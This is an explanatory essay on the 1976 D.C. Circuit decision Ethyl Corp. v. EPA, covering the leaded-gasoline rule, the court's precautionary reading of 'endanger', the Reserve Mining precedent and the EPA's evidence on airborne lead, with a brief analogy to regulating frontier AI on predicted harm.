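# Ethyl Corp. v. EPA and regulating predicted harm without observed injury

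## The lead rule and the court case

*Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976) is a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The judges voted five to four to uphold an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule that reduced the amount of lead refiners could put in gasoline. The EPA had no study showing that lead from car exhaust alone had made members of the public ill. It relied on predicted harm, meaning harm inferred from experiments, partial correlations and calculations. The companies that sued wanted evidence of observed injury, meaning harm that had already happened and been traced to exhaust.

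### Lead in gasoline

An engine knocks and loses power when some of its fuel detonates before the moment of greatest compression. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding about one part of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, to 1,300 parts of gasoline suppressed knock. Fuel that resists knock has a higher octane rating, and it let car makers build more efficient, higher-compression engines. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up the Ethyl Corporation to sell the additive, and refiners used it regularly from 1923. When the court ruled in 1976, about 90 percent of the motor gasoline made in the United States still contained lead.

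Doctors and physiologists objected to the additive almost at once because lead was a known poison. The best known critic, Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist and an authority on toxic gases, campaigned against it in the early 1920s. In the same decade, 17 workers at Ethyl, DuPont and Standard Oil died from lead exposure. A brief ban followed, but the authorities lifted it after the Surgeon General and a panel of scientists recommended doing so.

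Those deaths were observed injury, but to people in the plants. Whether the much lower concentrations of lead from car exhaust harmed the public was a separate question, and for decades the dominant voice on it was Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist who worked on behalf of the lead industry. His position, which critics later called the Kehoe rule, was roughly that use could continue until somebody showed that it did harm. Half a century later, the companies argued in court for much the same burden of proof.

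By then both sides agreed that lead is toxic in high concentrations and that people absorb some of it from the air. But people also took in lead from other sources. The average adult swallowed 200 to 300 micrograms a day with food, by the EPA's estimate, and absorbed about a tenth of it. Small children in old housing ate flakes of lead paint. Cars accounted for about 90 percent of the lead in the air, but once lead is in the bloodstream its source makes no difference to the body, and researchers could hardly ever isolate how much had come from exhaust.

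### What Congress allowed in 1970

Congress amended the Clean Air Act on 31 December 1970, weeks after the EPA was created. Section 211(c)(1)(A) let the agency's head, the Administrator, "control or prohibit" a fuel additive if its emission products "will endanger the public health or welfare". An agency makes an endangerment finding when it formally concludes that something meets a test of this kind. The section did not name any substance, but the D.C. Circuit had no doubt that Congress had lead in mind.

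Before using this power, the Administrator had to consider all the relevant medical and scientific evidence available to him. He also had to consider whether emission standards for new cars could achieve the same result. Congress preferred such standards because they left manufacturers free to choose their own methods. Before prohibiting an additive outright, he had to find that its likely replacement would be less dangerous.

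Congress gave the EPA a second ground for regulating lead, one that required no medical evidence. Section 211(c)(1)(B) let the agency act against a fuel additive that damaged emission controls, and lead ruins catalytic converters, which car makers were about to install to clean up other pollutants in exhaust. The EPA used this ground to require larger filling stations to sell at least one unleaded grade. Wright (1974), in *Amoco Oil Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, upheld nearly all of that rule for a panel of the same court.

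So some lead was going to leave gasoline whatever happened in the health case. But converters went only on new cars, and the health rule was for the cars already on the road, which would keep burning leaded gasoline until they wore out. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (1975), a comment in a legal periodical, reported that nobody disputed what lead did to converters, but that there was little agreement on anything about what exhaust lead did to people.

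### The rulemaking, 1971 to 1973

The EPA used informal rulemaking, the usual federal method. An agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, and issues a final rule with its reasons. It does not have to hold a trial or allow cross-examination. In the *Amoco* opinion, Judge J. Skelly Wright contrasted this process with that of a tribunal, which moves from raw evidence to a single conclusion. He wrote that an agency writing rules makes dozens of choices at once, many of them based on "projections from imperfect data" and "educated predictions".

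The agency gave advance notice in January 1971 that it was considering controls on lead to protect both health and catalytic converters. It published proposed rules on 23 February 1972, along with a staff paper, *Health Hazards of Lead*, which the judges later called the First Health Document. It took comments for 90 days, then for another 30, and held hearings in Washington, Dallas and Los Angeles.

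In this first paper the staff tried to relate the lead in people's blood directly to the concentration of lead in the air. The attempt drew criticism, much of it from other federal bodies. The director of President Nixon's science office wrote that nobody could establish such a correlation. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences also criticized the attempt, and an assistant secretary of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare suggested that the EPA had decided on grounds other than a hazard to health. The staff revised the paper several times that April. In June the agency asked doctors and scientists for help with the disputed points, including to what extent lead harms the body below openly toxic levels and how much of childhood lead poisoning comes from paint alone.

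The EPA changed its argument in the Second Health Document, which accompanied a new proposal on 10 January 1973. The agency now accepted that it could not identify the precise amount of airborne lead that endangers health, and would instead consider whether exhaust contributed significantly to people's total lead exposure from all sources. It acknowledged that no single study proved airborne lead by itself to be a hazard. This was the most important change in the proceeding, because the judges later argued only about the revised claim. Officials at the Interior Department, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the health department again gave negative reviews. The proposed limits barely changed. Lead would be gradually reduced to 1.25 grams per gallon of leaded gasoline, but the EPA delayed the timetable by a year because refiners needed time to adapt.

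The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA, and in late October 1973 the D.C. Circuit ordered the agency to decide within 30 days whether to regulate lead for health reasons. On 28 November the Administrator, Russell Train, issued the final rule and the Third Health Document.

The third paper again argued from total exposure. It added a longer review of the research, some newer studies, and the formal conclusion that lead from car exhaust will endanger public health. Wright found that the paper candidly discussed the studies on both sides, but Judge Malcolm Wilkey, who wrote the main dissent in 1976, complained that it did not discuss the contrary studies at all.

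Wilkey also objected to the procedure. Many of the studies had reached the agency less than sixty days before it issued the rule, so he thought the companies had no fair chance to challenge them. Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) gives a fairly persuasive answer. The EPA had put each new item in a public file and circulated a draft in October. The new studies were no more conclusive than the old ones, and the same objections applied to both. The important change had come with the second paper, on which everyone had been able to comment.

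The final rule limited the average lead content of all the gasoline a refiner produced, leaded and unleaded together. Earlier drafts had averaged over the leaded grades only, so the new figures look stricter than the old 1.25 grams, but the amount of lead reaching the air was to be the same. The limit started at 1.7 grams per gallon on 1 January 1975 and fell each year until it reached 0.5 grams in 1979. In its press release of 28 November, EPA (1973) listed a different schedule of 1.7 grams by July 1975, 1.2 by July 1976, 0.9 by July 1977 and 0.6 by July 1978, but the judges reviewed the one that ended at 0.5.

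The EPA expected the lead in an average gallon of gasoline to fall by 60 to 65 percent. It estimated that the rule would cost the oil industry up to $75 million, or less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. Small refineries got two extra years to comply.

### The litigation, 1973 to 1976

Four makers of lead additives (Ethyl, PPG Industries, DuPont and Nalco) and the National Petroleum Refiners Association challenged the rule. The Clean Air Act required them to file directly in the D.C. Circuit.

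A court reviewing this kind of rule hears no witnesses. The judges rely on the record, which consists of the studies, comments and explanations the agency had before it when it decided. In this case the record ran to more than 10,000 pages. How closely the judges scrutinize the rule depends on the test Congress has chosen. Some statutes require substantial-evidence review, in which judges ask whether the record holds enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the agency's finding. Congress had named no test for fuel rules, so the court applied the default, arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which judges ask whether the agency considered the relevant factors and whether its reasoning led rationally from the record to the rule. If so, they must uphold the rule even if they think the agency was mistaken. Wright wrote that, on the same record, the court might well have upheld the opposite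 decision, not to regulate lead.

A three-judge panel of the appeals court heard argument in September 1974 and set the rule aside on 20 December. The opinions followed in January. Wilkey wrote for himself and Judge Edward Tamm, and Wright dissented. In the panel opinion, *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), Wilkey gave two reasons for setting the rule aside, either of which would have been enough.

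The first concerned the statute. Wilkey held that before the EPA could act, it had to show that exhaust adds a measurable increment of lead to the human body and that this increment causes a significant health hazard. He called it preposterous to read the statute as requiring proof that exhaust would be harmful if it were the only source of lead. But he saw no real distinction between actual and potential harm, and he thought the only convincing proof that exhaust could do harm in the future was harm it had already done.

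His second reason was that the rule failed even on the EPA's own reading of the statute. He found fault with each of the main studies and concluded that the agency had made a "clear error of judgment". He compared the EPA to Hamlet stabbing blindly through the curtain and "inflicting anguish". Wright answered at the end of his 96-page dissent that he was moved instead by the anguish of the children and adults who had to go on breathing the lead.

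On 17 March 1975, less than three months after the panel ruled, the full court agreed to rehear the case en banc (before all its active judges). It also vacated the panel's judgment and opinions, leaving them without legal force. Only Tamm, Wilkey and George MacKinnon voted against rehearing, according to the order as printed in Environmental Law Reporter. The nine judges heard argument on 30 May and took almost ten months to decide.

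On 19 March 1976 the full court upheld the rule. Wright, who had dissented on the panel, wrote for the majority, which included Chief Judge David Bazelon and Judges Carl McGowan, Harold Leventhal and Spottswood Robinson. Wilkey dissented, joined by Tamm and Roger Robb, and MacKinnon dissented separately. Robb sided with the companies although he had not opposed the rehearing. Bazelon, whom the Environmental Law Reporter counted as the swing vote, agreed with the result but disagreed with Wright about how closely judges should examine technical evidence.

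The court held that the Administrator may find that a fuel additive "will endanger" public health when it presents a significant risk of harm, without proof that the harm has already occurred. He may also count the additive's contribution together with people's exposure from other sources. The court further held that the EPA's finding that lead from exhaust presented such a risk was not arbitrary or capricious, because it had a rational basis in the record.

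Wilkey, writing for the dissenters, said that the EPA could regulate lead later if it developed sufficient evidence. The companies asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and on 14 June 1976 it declined. Such a refusal leaves the lower court's decision in place without deciding whether it was right.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises a similar problem. Some researchers predict that these models could cause a catastrophe, but none has happened yet. Whether a regulator could restrict them based on a prediction, as the EPA restricted lead, depends first on how Wright and his colleagues interpreted the word "endanger".

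## What "endanger" means: probability, severity and total exposure

The companies argued in the D.C. Circuit that "will endanger" required the EPA to prove actual harm, a standard under which the agency could not have defended the lead rule. Ethyl argued alternatively that the harm had to be at least probable. It also argued that lead from gasoline had to be dangerous "in and of itself", without counting the lead that people took in from food, water and paint. Wright rejected all of these arguments. *When Must EPA Set Ambient Air Quality Standards?* (Oren, 2012) calls his opinion seminal in environmental law because it explicitly let the EPA regulate under uncertainty.

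### Threatened harm and actual harm

Wright began with ordinary usage, in which a plague or hurricane can endanger a town without hurting anyone. So a law that lets an agency act on danger must let it act before harm occurs. Wright called such a law a precautionary statute.

Ethyl objected that people know from experience what plagues and storms do, whereas no community had lived through a mass poisoning from car exhaust. In a footnote, Wright conceded that there were "no past disasters of the kind anticipated". He thought this was inevitable, since nobody had ever put so much lead into the air. In his view, Congress had passed section 211 to spare the public from finding out by experience. His answer applies only partly to other unprecedented harms, because doctors already knew lead poisoning well, even though the source and scale of the exposure were new.

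The companies also compared section 211 with two other sections of the Clean Air Act. Section 108 told the Administrator to list every air pollutant that in his judgment "has an adverse effect" on public health or welfare. Once a pollutant was listed, the EPA had a year to set national limits on its concentration in outdoor air, and every state had to work out how to meet them, with health taking priority over cost. Despite these consequences, the companies claimed that section 108 required less evidence than section 211, partly because Congress had written "in his judgment" into section 108 but not into section 211.

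The D.C. Circuit read the comparison the other way. "Has an adverse effect" describes harm that is already happening, and Wright thought Congress could sensibly want firm proof before starting such a disruptive process. Congress added precaution later in that process, by telling the EPA to set the limits with "an adequate margin of safety". Where Congress wanted to cover harm not yet observed, it wrote "known or anticipated adverse effects", as in section 109. In section 211 it wrote "endanger", which must mean something different from actual harm unless Congress chose its words carelessly.

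This is a good argument about wording, but it has an awkward result. On Wright's reading, the EPA needed more proof to set a national air standard for lead than to change the composition of the nation's gasoline. The Natural Resources Defense Council, which supported the EPA in the case, had urged the judges to treat the two tests as the same, but Wright refused. The Environmental Law Reporter comment on the decision raised another problem. On 1 March 1976, less than three weeks earlier, a federal judge in New York had ruled that the EPA must list lead under section 108 because the Administrator had already determined that it had an adverse effect on health. If "adverse effect" meant actual harm, the agency had committed itself to a claim of actual harm in New York while claiming only a significant risk in Washington. In the comment's view, the evidence in *Ethyl* would support only the claim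 about risk.

Section 202, on emissions from new cars, gave the companies' argument weaker support. It covered emissions that cause, or are "likely to cause or to contribute to", air pollution which endangers health. Ethyl took "likely" to mean that Congress had allowed regulation of merely likely dangers under section 202 and had required more under section 211. Wright pointed out that "likely" applies to the link between the exhaust and the polluted air, not to the link between the air and people's health. Congress had a reason to be lenient about the first link. Hydrocarbons from a tailpipe, for instance, are not always dangerous themselves, but they react in sunlight to form dangerous smog. Wright found that the two sections treated the danger to health identically.

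### Facts and judgments about risk

The demand for actual harm rested on a broader claim that the EPA could act only on proven facts. The House of Representatives' 1970 bill would have imposed a similar limit by requiring "specific findings derived from relevant medical and scientific evidence". Representative Staggers, who chaired the committee that drafted it, told members that the Administrator would have to prove the danger "by facts". The Senate's version had no such requirement. The committee that reconciled the two bills followed the Senate, so the final law required the Administrator only to consider the evidence.

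Wright concluded that Congress had left the question of danger to the agency's judgment. He had to infer this because the conference committee never gave its reasons, but the inference is fairly strong. Congress kept a requirement for findings in the neighbouring provision on damage to catalytic converters, where tests can settle whether lead ruins a converter. The D.C. Circuit treated danger as a different sort of question, because an agency must assess a risk before it can decide that the risk is significant.

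The court therefore let the Administrator draw conclusions from relationships that scientists suspected but had not fully substantiated, from trends, from projections based on imperfect data, and from preliminary results. It called such conclusions risk assessments, but it did not let him act on "hunches or wild guesses". Wright gave practical reasons for not waiting for certainty. Lead emissions had been at their current levels for 15 or 20 years at most, and the EPA was worried about a lifetime of exposure. Everyone breathed some lead, so researchers had no unexposed group for comparison, and they could not ethically give volunteers harmful doses to get results sooner.

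Wright also thought that the companies had confused scientific proof with legal proof. He wrote that scientists call something a fact when they are 95 percent certain of it, while a jury in an ordinary civil case needs only 51 percent. This comparison is rough, because the usual 5 percent threshold in science is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong if there were no real effect. Passing that test does not make a result 95 percent certain. But Wright was right that courts routinely act on evidence that would not meet a scientific journal's standards.

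Wilkey concluded the opposite from the word "consider", that the Administrator had to base his decision on the medical and scientific evidence alone. The Environmental Law Reporter comment called this reading overextended, which seems right, because one can consider evidence without relying on it exclusively. Wilkey wrote on rehearing that the dispute over the legal standard was a matter of semantics, and he based his dissent mainly on the evidence and the procedure.

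### Probability and severity

Ethyl argued as a fallback that the harm must at least be probable, which was harder to dismiss. The dictionary Wright consulted defined "endanger" as bringing someone into "peril of probable harm or loss". He admitted that this favoured Ethyl, but said courts had not always read the word so strictly. When the law allowed few grounds for divorce, Iowa judges had granted divorces for treatment that "endangers the life" of a spouse even when there was only the slightest possibility of death. In 1966 they did so for mistreatment that had cost a spouse rest and peace of mind.

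Ethyl also argued that the word "will" required extra certainty. Wright replied that when Congress wanted more certainty, it said so explicitly, as in other provisions that used "clearly endanger" or "imminent and substantial endangerment." He took "will" to mean only that there must be a danger.

In place of a fixed probability, the D.C. Circuit adopted a rule with two elements, probability and severity. Both "a lesser risk of a greater harm" and "a greater risk of a lesser harm" can endanger the public. ("Risk" in these phrases means probability alone.) Wright did not write the rule as a formula, but the natural way to do so is

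p × H ≥ T

where p is the probability that the harm will happen, H is the size of the harm if it does, and T is the threshold at which the agency may act. The product p × H is the expected harm.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 100 expected cases of serious illness and an agency is looking at three substances.

| Substance (invented) | Probability of harm | Cases if harm occurs | Expected cases | May the agency act if harm must be probable? | May it act if p × H must reach 100? |
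|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 200 | 120 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 2% | 10,000 | 200 | No | Yes |
| C | 60% | 50 | 30 | Yes | No |

Ethyl's test would prevent the agency from acting against substance B, which has the largest expected harm of the three, but let it act against substance C, which has the smallest. Under the formula, the agency could act against B but not C. Wright's rule is not always more favourable to regulators than Ethyl's, because a probable harm can be too small to count.

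### The *Reserve Mining* case

Wright relied mainly on *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) as authority. The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, had decided the case. Reserve, owned by the steel companies Armco and Republic, mined taconite, a low-grade iron ore. From 1955 it processed the ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, on the shore of Lake Superior. The plant crushed the ore, pulled out the iron with magnets and flushed the rest into the lake, about 67,000 tons a day, under a permit the state had granted in 1947.

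The federal government sued Reserve in February 1972, and Minnesota, Wisconsin, Michigan and several environmental groups joined the suit. The parties argued about ordinary water pollution until June 1973, when the plaintiffs claimed that the ore contained mineral fibres substantially identical to a type of asbestos. Workers who inhale asbestos have higher rates of several cancers. Duluth and other towns took their drinking water from the lake. Reserve denied that the fibres were asbestos and maintained that most of the waste sank to the bottom as planned.

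The trial took 139 days, with more than 100 witnesses and over 1,600 exhibits. On 20 April 1974 the judge, Miles Lord, ordered the plant to stop its discharges at once, which in effect closed it. In his opinion in *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), Lord called the hazard serious but its extent "impossible to accurately quantify", because a significant increase in asbestos diseases appears only 15 to 20 years after people are first exposed. The plant had been running for 19 years. According to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, 3,000 jobs and 12 percent of the country's iron ore were at stake. Reserve got the appeals court to suspend the order within three days.

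In its full decision of March 1975, the Eighth Circuit upheld the injunction but changed its terms, even though it found that nobody had yet shown any harm to public health and that the danger was not imminent. The judges had no history of people falling ill from swallowing the fibres in the water, so they relied on an inference from asbestos workers, whose higher rates of stomach and bowel cancer might come from fibres they had swallowed. The judges called this an "acceptable but unproved" medical theory and described the probability of harm as low. They still held that the discharge was "endangering the health or welfare of persons" under the federal water pollution law.

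The judges nevertheless gave Reserve a reasonable time to move its waste disposal to land or close. Resources reported that the company would get a year to shut down if the parties could not agree on a site. The judges were stricter about dust from the plant, telling Reserve to start reducing it promptly, because researchers had found a link between cancer and inhaled asbestos. Reserve proposed to spend about $243 million on a disposal site seven miles inland. According to the Minnesota Supreme Court's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Minnesota Pollution Control Agency* (1978), the eventual deadline for ending the dumping in the lake was 15 April 1980, five years after the judges had found that it endangered people.

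The judges acted despite the low probability, but they chose a milder remedy because of it. Wright saw a parallel in the lead rule, which required a gradual reduction rather than a ban.

*Reserve Mining* is a slightly weaker precedent than the D.C. Circuit made it appear. The Eighth Circuit had taken much of its reading of "endangering" from Wright's dissent at the panel stage of *Ethyl*, so when Wright cited the decision a year later as fully in accord with his view, he was partly citing his own reasoning. The decision still carries some weight because it was unanimous and followed a very long trial.

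Wright also claimed too much for the case when he wrote that it "convincingly demonstrates" that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Read literally, this means that if the harm doubles, half the probability is enough. But one case in which a low probability of cancer was sufficient can at most suggest that the required probability falls as the harm grows, not how fast it falls. Wright also did not specify a threshold or a unit of harm, which an actual proportion would need, and he declined to rank lead poisoning against cancer because that would be "a bizarre exercise in balancing horrors". He probably meant only that judges should require less probability when the stakes are higher.

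Wright did not have to decide whether cancer is worse than lead poisoning, because the EPA had found a "significant" risk, which he considered much more certain than the risk in *Reserve Mining*. Even if cancer is worse, he reasoned, a larger chance of lead poisoning could still amount to a danger. The companies had pointed out that lead, unlike substances that cause cancer, has a known safe level of exposure. Wright replied that this has no bearing on how bad lead poisoning is, but does affect how far an agency should go in regulating it. The EPA had cut lead to a level it thought safe, whereas the Labor Department had cut a workplace carcinogen to the lowest detectable level.

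### How small a chance is enough

The formula works poorly at the extremes. If an accident had a one-in-a-million chance of happening and would make a billion people ill, the expected harm would be 1,000 cases. That is ten times the threshold in the example above, so the agency could act. Under the formula, it could act on any probability, however tiny, as long as somebody could describe a large enough disaster.

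Wright acknowledged the difficulty in note 32, writing that the rule "must be confined to reasonable limits". His example was *Carolina Environmental Study Group v. United States* (1975), in which judges of his own court had considered the worst class of nuclear reactor accident. They accepted that it would be a disaster of "ultimate severity and horrible consequences", but found it so unlikely that the Atomic Energy Commission's minimal discussion of it when assessing a new reactor was enough. At the other extreme, Wright added, even the certainty of a trivial harm might not justify government action.

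The D.C. Circuit recognized a floor in principle but did not say where it is. In note 17, which note 31 refers back to, Wright wrote that the court need not decide how remote a harm could be and still count, because a significant risk was enough for this case. Under note 32, each combination of probability and severity depends on the facts. The reactor case does not help much in finding the floor. The judges there let an agency say little about a remote catastrophe, but they did not hold that an agency lacks the power to guard against one. A court that defers to agencies could easily allow both.

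Note 33 comes closest to setting a lower limit. Nalco had accused the EPA of treating every risk as a danger. Wright answered that the EPA had not done so, because a risk to health is not necessarily a danger to health, but a significant risk of widespread lead poisoning is. The court did not have to decide more than that. Anyone who uses *Ethyl* to justify regulating a much smaller chance of a much larger harm is relying on the court's reasoning and on *Reserve Mining*, and would have to show that the chance is not as remote as the reactor accident. The court did not put a figure on "significant", and the Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision made "significant risk" a more demanding standard for workplace rules.

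MacKinnon, dissenting, wanted a minimum standard for the evidence. He agreed that section 211 gave the EPA "strong precautionary powers" and that the danger could lie in the future, but he required "some showing" of an actual danger with a "rational, demonstrable basis in fact". He was alarmed that Wright had asked how else regulators could act when they had only a "slight or nonexistent data base". MacKinnon thought that if the court meant this literally, it was letting the agency speculate and claiming more power for the EPA than upholding the rule required.

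MacKinnon had a point about Wright's language. Wright's holding was more careful, since it required the Administrator to consider the available facts and justify his conclusions rationally, which a regulator with no data could hardly do. The two judges still seem to differ on how much of the chain of reasoning must rest on established facts. MacKinnon thought that the EPA had not yet met his standard but might do so if the court sent the rule back for more work. Counting him, six of the nine judges agreed that section 211 was precautionary, so the court was less closely divided on the statute's meaning than on the outcome.

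### Counting lead from every source

Ethyl's argument that exhaust must be dangerous "in and of itself" would have defeated almost any rule on lead. Doctors measure a person's exposure by blood lead level, in micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, nearly the same as the modern unit, micrograms per decilitre. The D.C. Circuit said that symptoms of poisoning appear at 80 to 100 micrograms and above, and that some cases could occur at 50 to 60.

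Wright asked the companies to imagine a person whose lead level was 30 micrograms, all of it from the air. That person would be in no danger. If the person's diet added another 30, the total would be 60, which Wright called a definite threat to health. Under Ethyl's test, the EPA could not regulate the lead in the air, because 30 micrograms alone is harmless. By the same logic, no one could regulate the lead in the food, which also contributed only 30. Except possibly for leaded paint, no single source was a threat by itself. Wright compared assessing each source separately to working out the effect of the fifteenth sleeping pill in an overdose.

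Ethyl's evidence that Congress intended such a test was weak. The company quoted Senator Baker, who told the Senate that the agency could act on fuels whose emissions "in and of themselves" endanger health. But Baker was distinguishing those fuels from ones that cause harm indirectly, by damaging emission controls, and a few sentences earlier he had mentioned how much lead people get from food. Ethyl also noted that section 202 covers emissions that "contribute to" air pollution, while section 211 lacks those words. Wright answered that the words concern what the polluted air is made of, not whether the EPA may consider lead from the air together with lead from food.

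So the EPA could start from total exposure and regulate exhaust if exhaust was a significant part of it. Without the word "significant", a source that added one microgram to 59 would be as open to regulation as one that added 30. In note 62 Wright accepted that a minimal contribution would not be enough, but he again gave no figure. He considered the separate effect of exhaust useless for deciding whether there was a danger, but useful for deciding whether controlling gasoline would do any good. People also dispute how much an AI model adds to existing risk, which is called its marginal risk.

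This is arguably hard on the companies, since the EPA agreed that most people got more lead from food and picked gasoline partly because it was the easiest source to reduce. Wright saw nothing wrong with that. If several sources together make people ill, someone has to choose where to cut, and it is reasonable to start where a large cut is feasible. But the argument depends on exhaust supplying a significant share of the lead in people's blood, and the studies conflicted on that question.

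### The 1977 wording

Some people in Congress had worried about the courts even before Wright's opinion. By February 1975, the panel had struck down the lead rule, and the appeals court in the Minnesota case had so far only suspended the closure order. That month, Gershon Fishbein wrote in the *Washington Post* that both courts had faulted the EPA for lacking definite proof. A senator had the article printed in the Congressional Record.

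Both courts had favored precaution by the time Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977, and Congress wrote that position into the law. The EPA could now act on pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". This phrase appears in sections 108, 202 and 211. In section 108, as Oren quotes it, the phrase replaced "has an adverse effect". The amendment thus removed the contrast with section 108 on which Wright had built part of his argument. That contrast was no longer needed, because none of the three sections now required proof of actual harm.

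The House committee wrote in its report that one purpose of the bill was "to emphasize the preventive or precautionary nature of the act", so that regulation could prevent harm before it occurred. Wright had described section 211 in nearly the same way. In 2006, four former heads of the EPA, including Browner, Reilly and Russell Train, who had issued the lead rule, quoted the passage to the Supreme Court in *Brief of Former EPA Administrators*. They cited the report alongside the *Ethyl* opinion to show that the agency must act preventively.

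Congress did not specify how likely or how large a harm must be. The word "reasonably" excludes far-fetched predictions, much as Wright's "reasonable limits" did, but it is no more exact.

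## The evidence on lead from gasoline, study by study

The 1977 wording came too late for the lead case, in which the D.C. Circuit had to decide in 1976 whether the evidence the EPA held in November 1973 showed a significant risk. By Wright's account, the companies conceded that lead has no known function in the body and that enough of it causes anemia, paralysis, nerve damage and death. They did not deny that refiners used more than 250,000 tons of it a year, or that people absorb some lead from the air. Air over the largest American cities held 2,000 times as much lead as air over the middle of the Pacific. Only Ethyl disputed the EPA's estimate that cars produced about 90 percent of airborne lead. If anything, the estimate was cautious, since a National Academy of Sciences panel had attributed to gasoline about 98 percent of traceable airborne lead.

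The companies contested three further steps in the EPA's reasoning. First, the EPA treated a blood lead level of 40 micrograms as a warning and claimed that many people were above it. Second, it claimed that people absorb a significant amount of lead from the air. Third, it hypothesized that small children swallow lead from exhaust when they eat dust and dirt.

### Forty micrograms as a warning level

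The Public Health Service had advised doctors to regard 80 micrograms as unequivocal lead poisoning, and 50 to 79 as a reason to evaluate the patient immediately. It considered 40 or more a sign that an older child or adult had absorbed too much lead. The EPA adopted the 40 figure, although its staff wrote that this level "does not represent a sharp demarcation between health and disease". The staff tentatively linked levels of 40 to 60 with subclinical changes, which tests can detect in people without symptoms.

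Wright thought the companies disputed this figure, but Wilkey thought they accepted it for limited purposes and only wanted to stress that the EPA itself knew of no functional injury between 40 and 60. Nobody claimed that a person at 40 was ill. The EPA used "overexposed" to mean above a level that included some safety margin. Wright considered it "logically unassailable" to set the danger point a little below the level at which damage may occur, which seems right under a precautionary statute.

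The number of people above 40 was harder to establish. The EPA estimated that up to 25 percent of urban children were above that level. The companies did not deny that many children had high levels, but they did deny that gasoline was the main reason. The EPA had thin evidence for its claim that "a small but significant portion" of urban adults were also above 40. The largest survey, the Seven Cities Study, found at most three of 1,935 people (0.15 percent) at 40 or above. Tepper and Levin of the University of Cincinnati completed it in 1972 under a contract with the EPA. In the EPA's table, one of 55 women living near freeways had reached that level, as had 0.8 percent of a mixed urban sample of 423 people and 2.7 percent of another of 833.

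The EPA relied more on people who worked in traffic, such as police officers, mail carriers, parking attendants and service station staff, among whom high lead levels were common. Wright defended this by comparing these groups to an early warning system, since they breathe the same air as everyone else but more of it, so effects appear in them first. Wilkey objected that this explanation was Wright's own and was not in the EPA's paper. He also pointed out that some of these people worked in tunnels and closed garages, and that mechanics and station attendants came into contact with lead in other ways.

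In the vacated 1975 opinion, the D.C. Circuit panel suggested that Congress might have wanted workplace law to address a hazard confined to a few occupations, rather than a rule affecting 213 million Americans. Wright replied that he was baffled about how workplace rules could protect a mail carrier from the air on the street, except by issuing gas masks.

### The EPA's calculation

For its first attempt to relate blood lead directly to the air, the EPA used a formula known as the Goldsmith-Hexter regression equation, from which the staff hoped to work back to a safe concentration. In its February 1972 proposal the agency named 2 micrograms per cubic metre, averaged over at least three months, as the level above which lead endangered health. (The printed dissent has "milligrams", evidently a slip.)

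The equation failed because it ignored differences in diet. Adults swallowed 100 to 500 micrograms of lead a day in their food and absorbed about a tenth of it, or 10 to 50 micrograms. So two people breathing identical air could differ by as much as 40 micrograms a day in the lead they absorbed, because of what they ate. This criticism led the EPA to change its argument in its second paper.

The agency later made a more limited calculation using data from Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's own toxicologist. Kehoe had given volunteers measured amounts of extra lead and followed the level in their blood. One of them, whom he called S.W., normally took in 300 micrograms a day with food. Kehoe doubled this to 600, and S.W.'s blood lead rose to 40. A tenth of 600 is 60, so S.W. had been absorbing about 60 micrograms a day. The EPA then asked how much lead the air would have to contain for someone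 on an ordinary diet to absorb the same 60:

- from food: 300 micrograms × 10% = 30 micrograms a day
- from air: 20 cubic metres × 5 micrograms per cubic metre × 30% = 30 micrograms a day
- total: 60 micrograms a day

The EPA therefore estimated that a "standard" man who breathed 20 cubic metres of air a day and absorbed 30 percent of the lead in it would reach 40 micrograms within a year if the air contained 5 micrograms of lead per cubic metre. The air in parts of several large cities contained that much lead.

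The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The EPA also tried 15 cubic metres of air a day, and absorption of 17 and 37 percent. If food supplies D micrograms a day, a person breathes V cubic metres and the lungs absorb a fraction f of the lead, the concentration needed is (60 − D) ÷ (V × f). The EPA's ranges give these answers, in micrograms per cubic metre:

| Air breathed per day | Lead absorbed from it | Concentration needed if food supplies 30 | Concentration needed if food supplies 20 |
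|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m³ | 37% | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 20 m³ | 30% | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 20 m³ | 17% | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| 15 m³ | 37% | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| 15 m³ | 30% | 6.7 | 8.9 |
| 15 m³ | 17% | 11.8 | 15.7 |

The smaller figures match lead levels in the air in parts of some cities, but the largest are well above the levels people breathed outdoors. Wright was satisfied that existing city air would be enough in at least half the cases the EPA considered.

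The companies said the calculation revived the abandoned equation, and Wright retorted that they had hardly tried to understand it. He was right that the two differ, because the new calculation is for a person with a specified diet and is not presented as a prediction of everybody's blood lead. But it is still based on one man's response to lead in his food, so its value as evidence depended largely on whether measurements of other people agreed with it.

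### Surveys of people in city air

The Seven Cities researchers found no statistically significant relationship between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood, though they had hoped to find a positive one. New Yorkers had less lead in their blood than Philadelphians, although New York's air contained somewhat more lead. Within every metropolitan area, however, people in the city had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs, where the air was cleaner. The researchers thought airborne lead was the "most probable interpretation" of this pattern.

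The EPA set aside the comparison between cities and used the one within them. It reasoned that diets differ between distant cities, which could hide the effect of lead in the air, but are roughly alike within one area. Wilkey found this incredible. If diet could spoil a comparison between New York and Philadelphia, he asked, how could it not matter between Harlem and Scarsdale, a wealthy suburb of New York?

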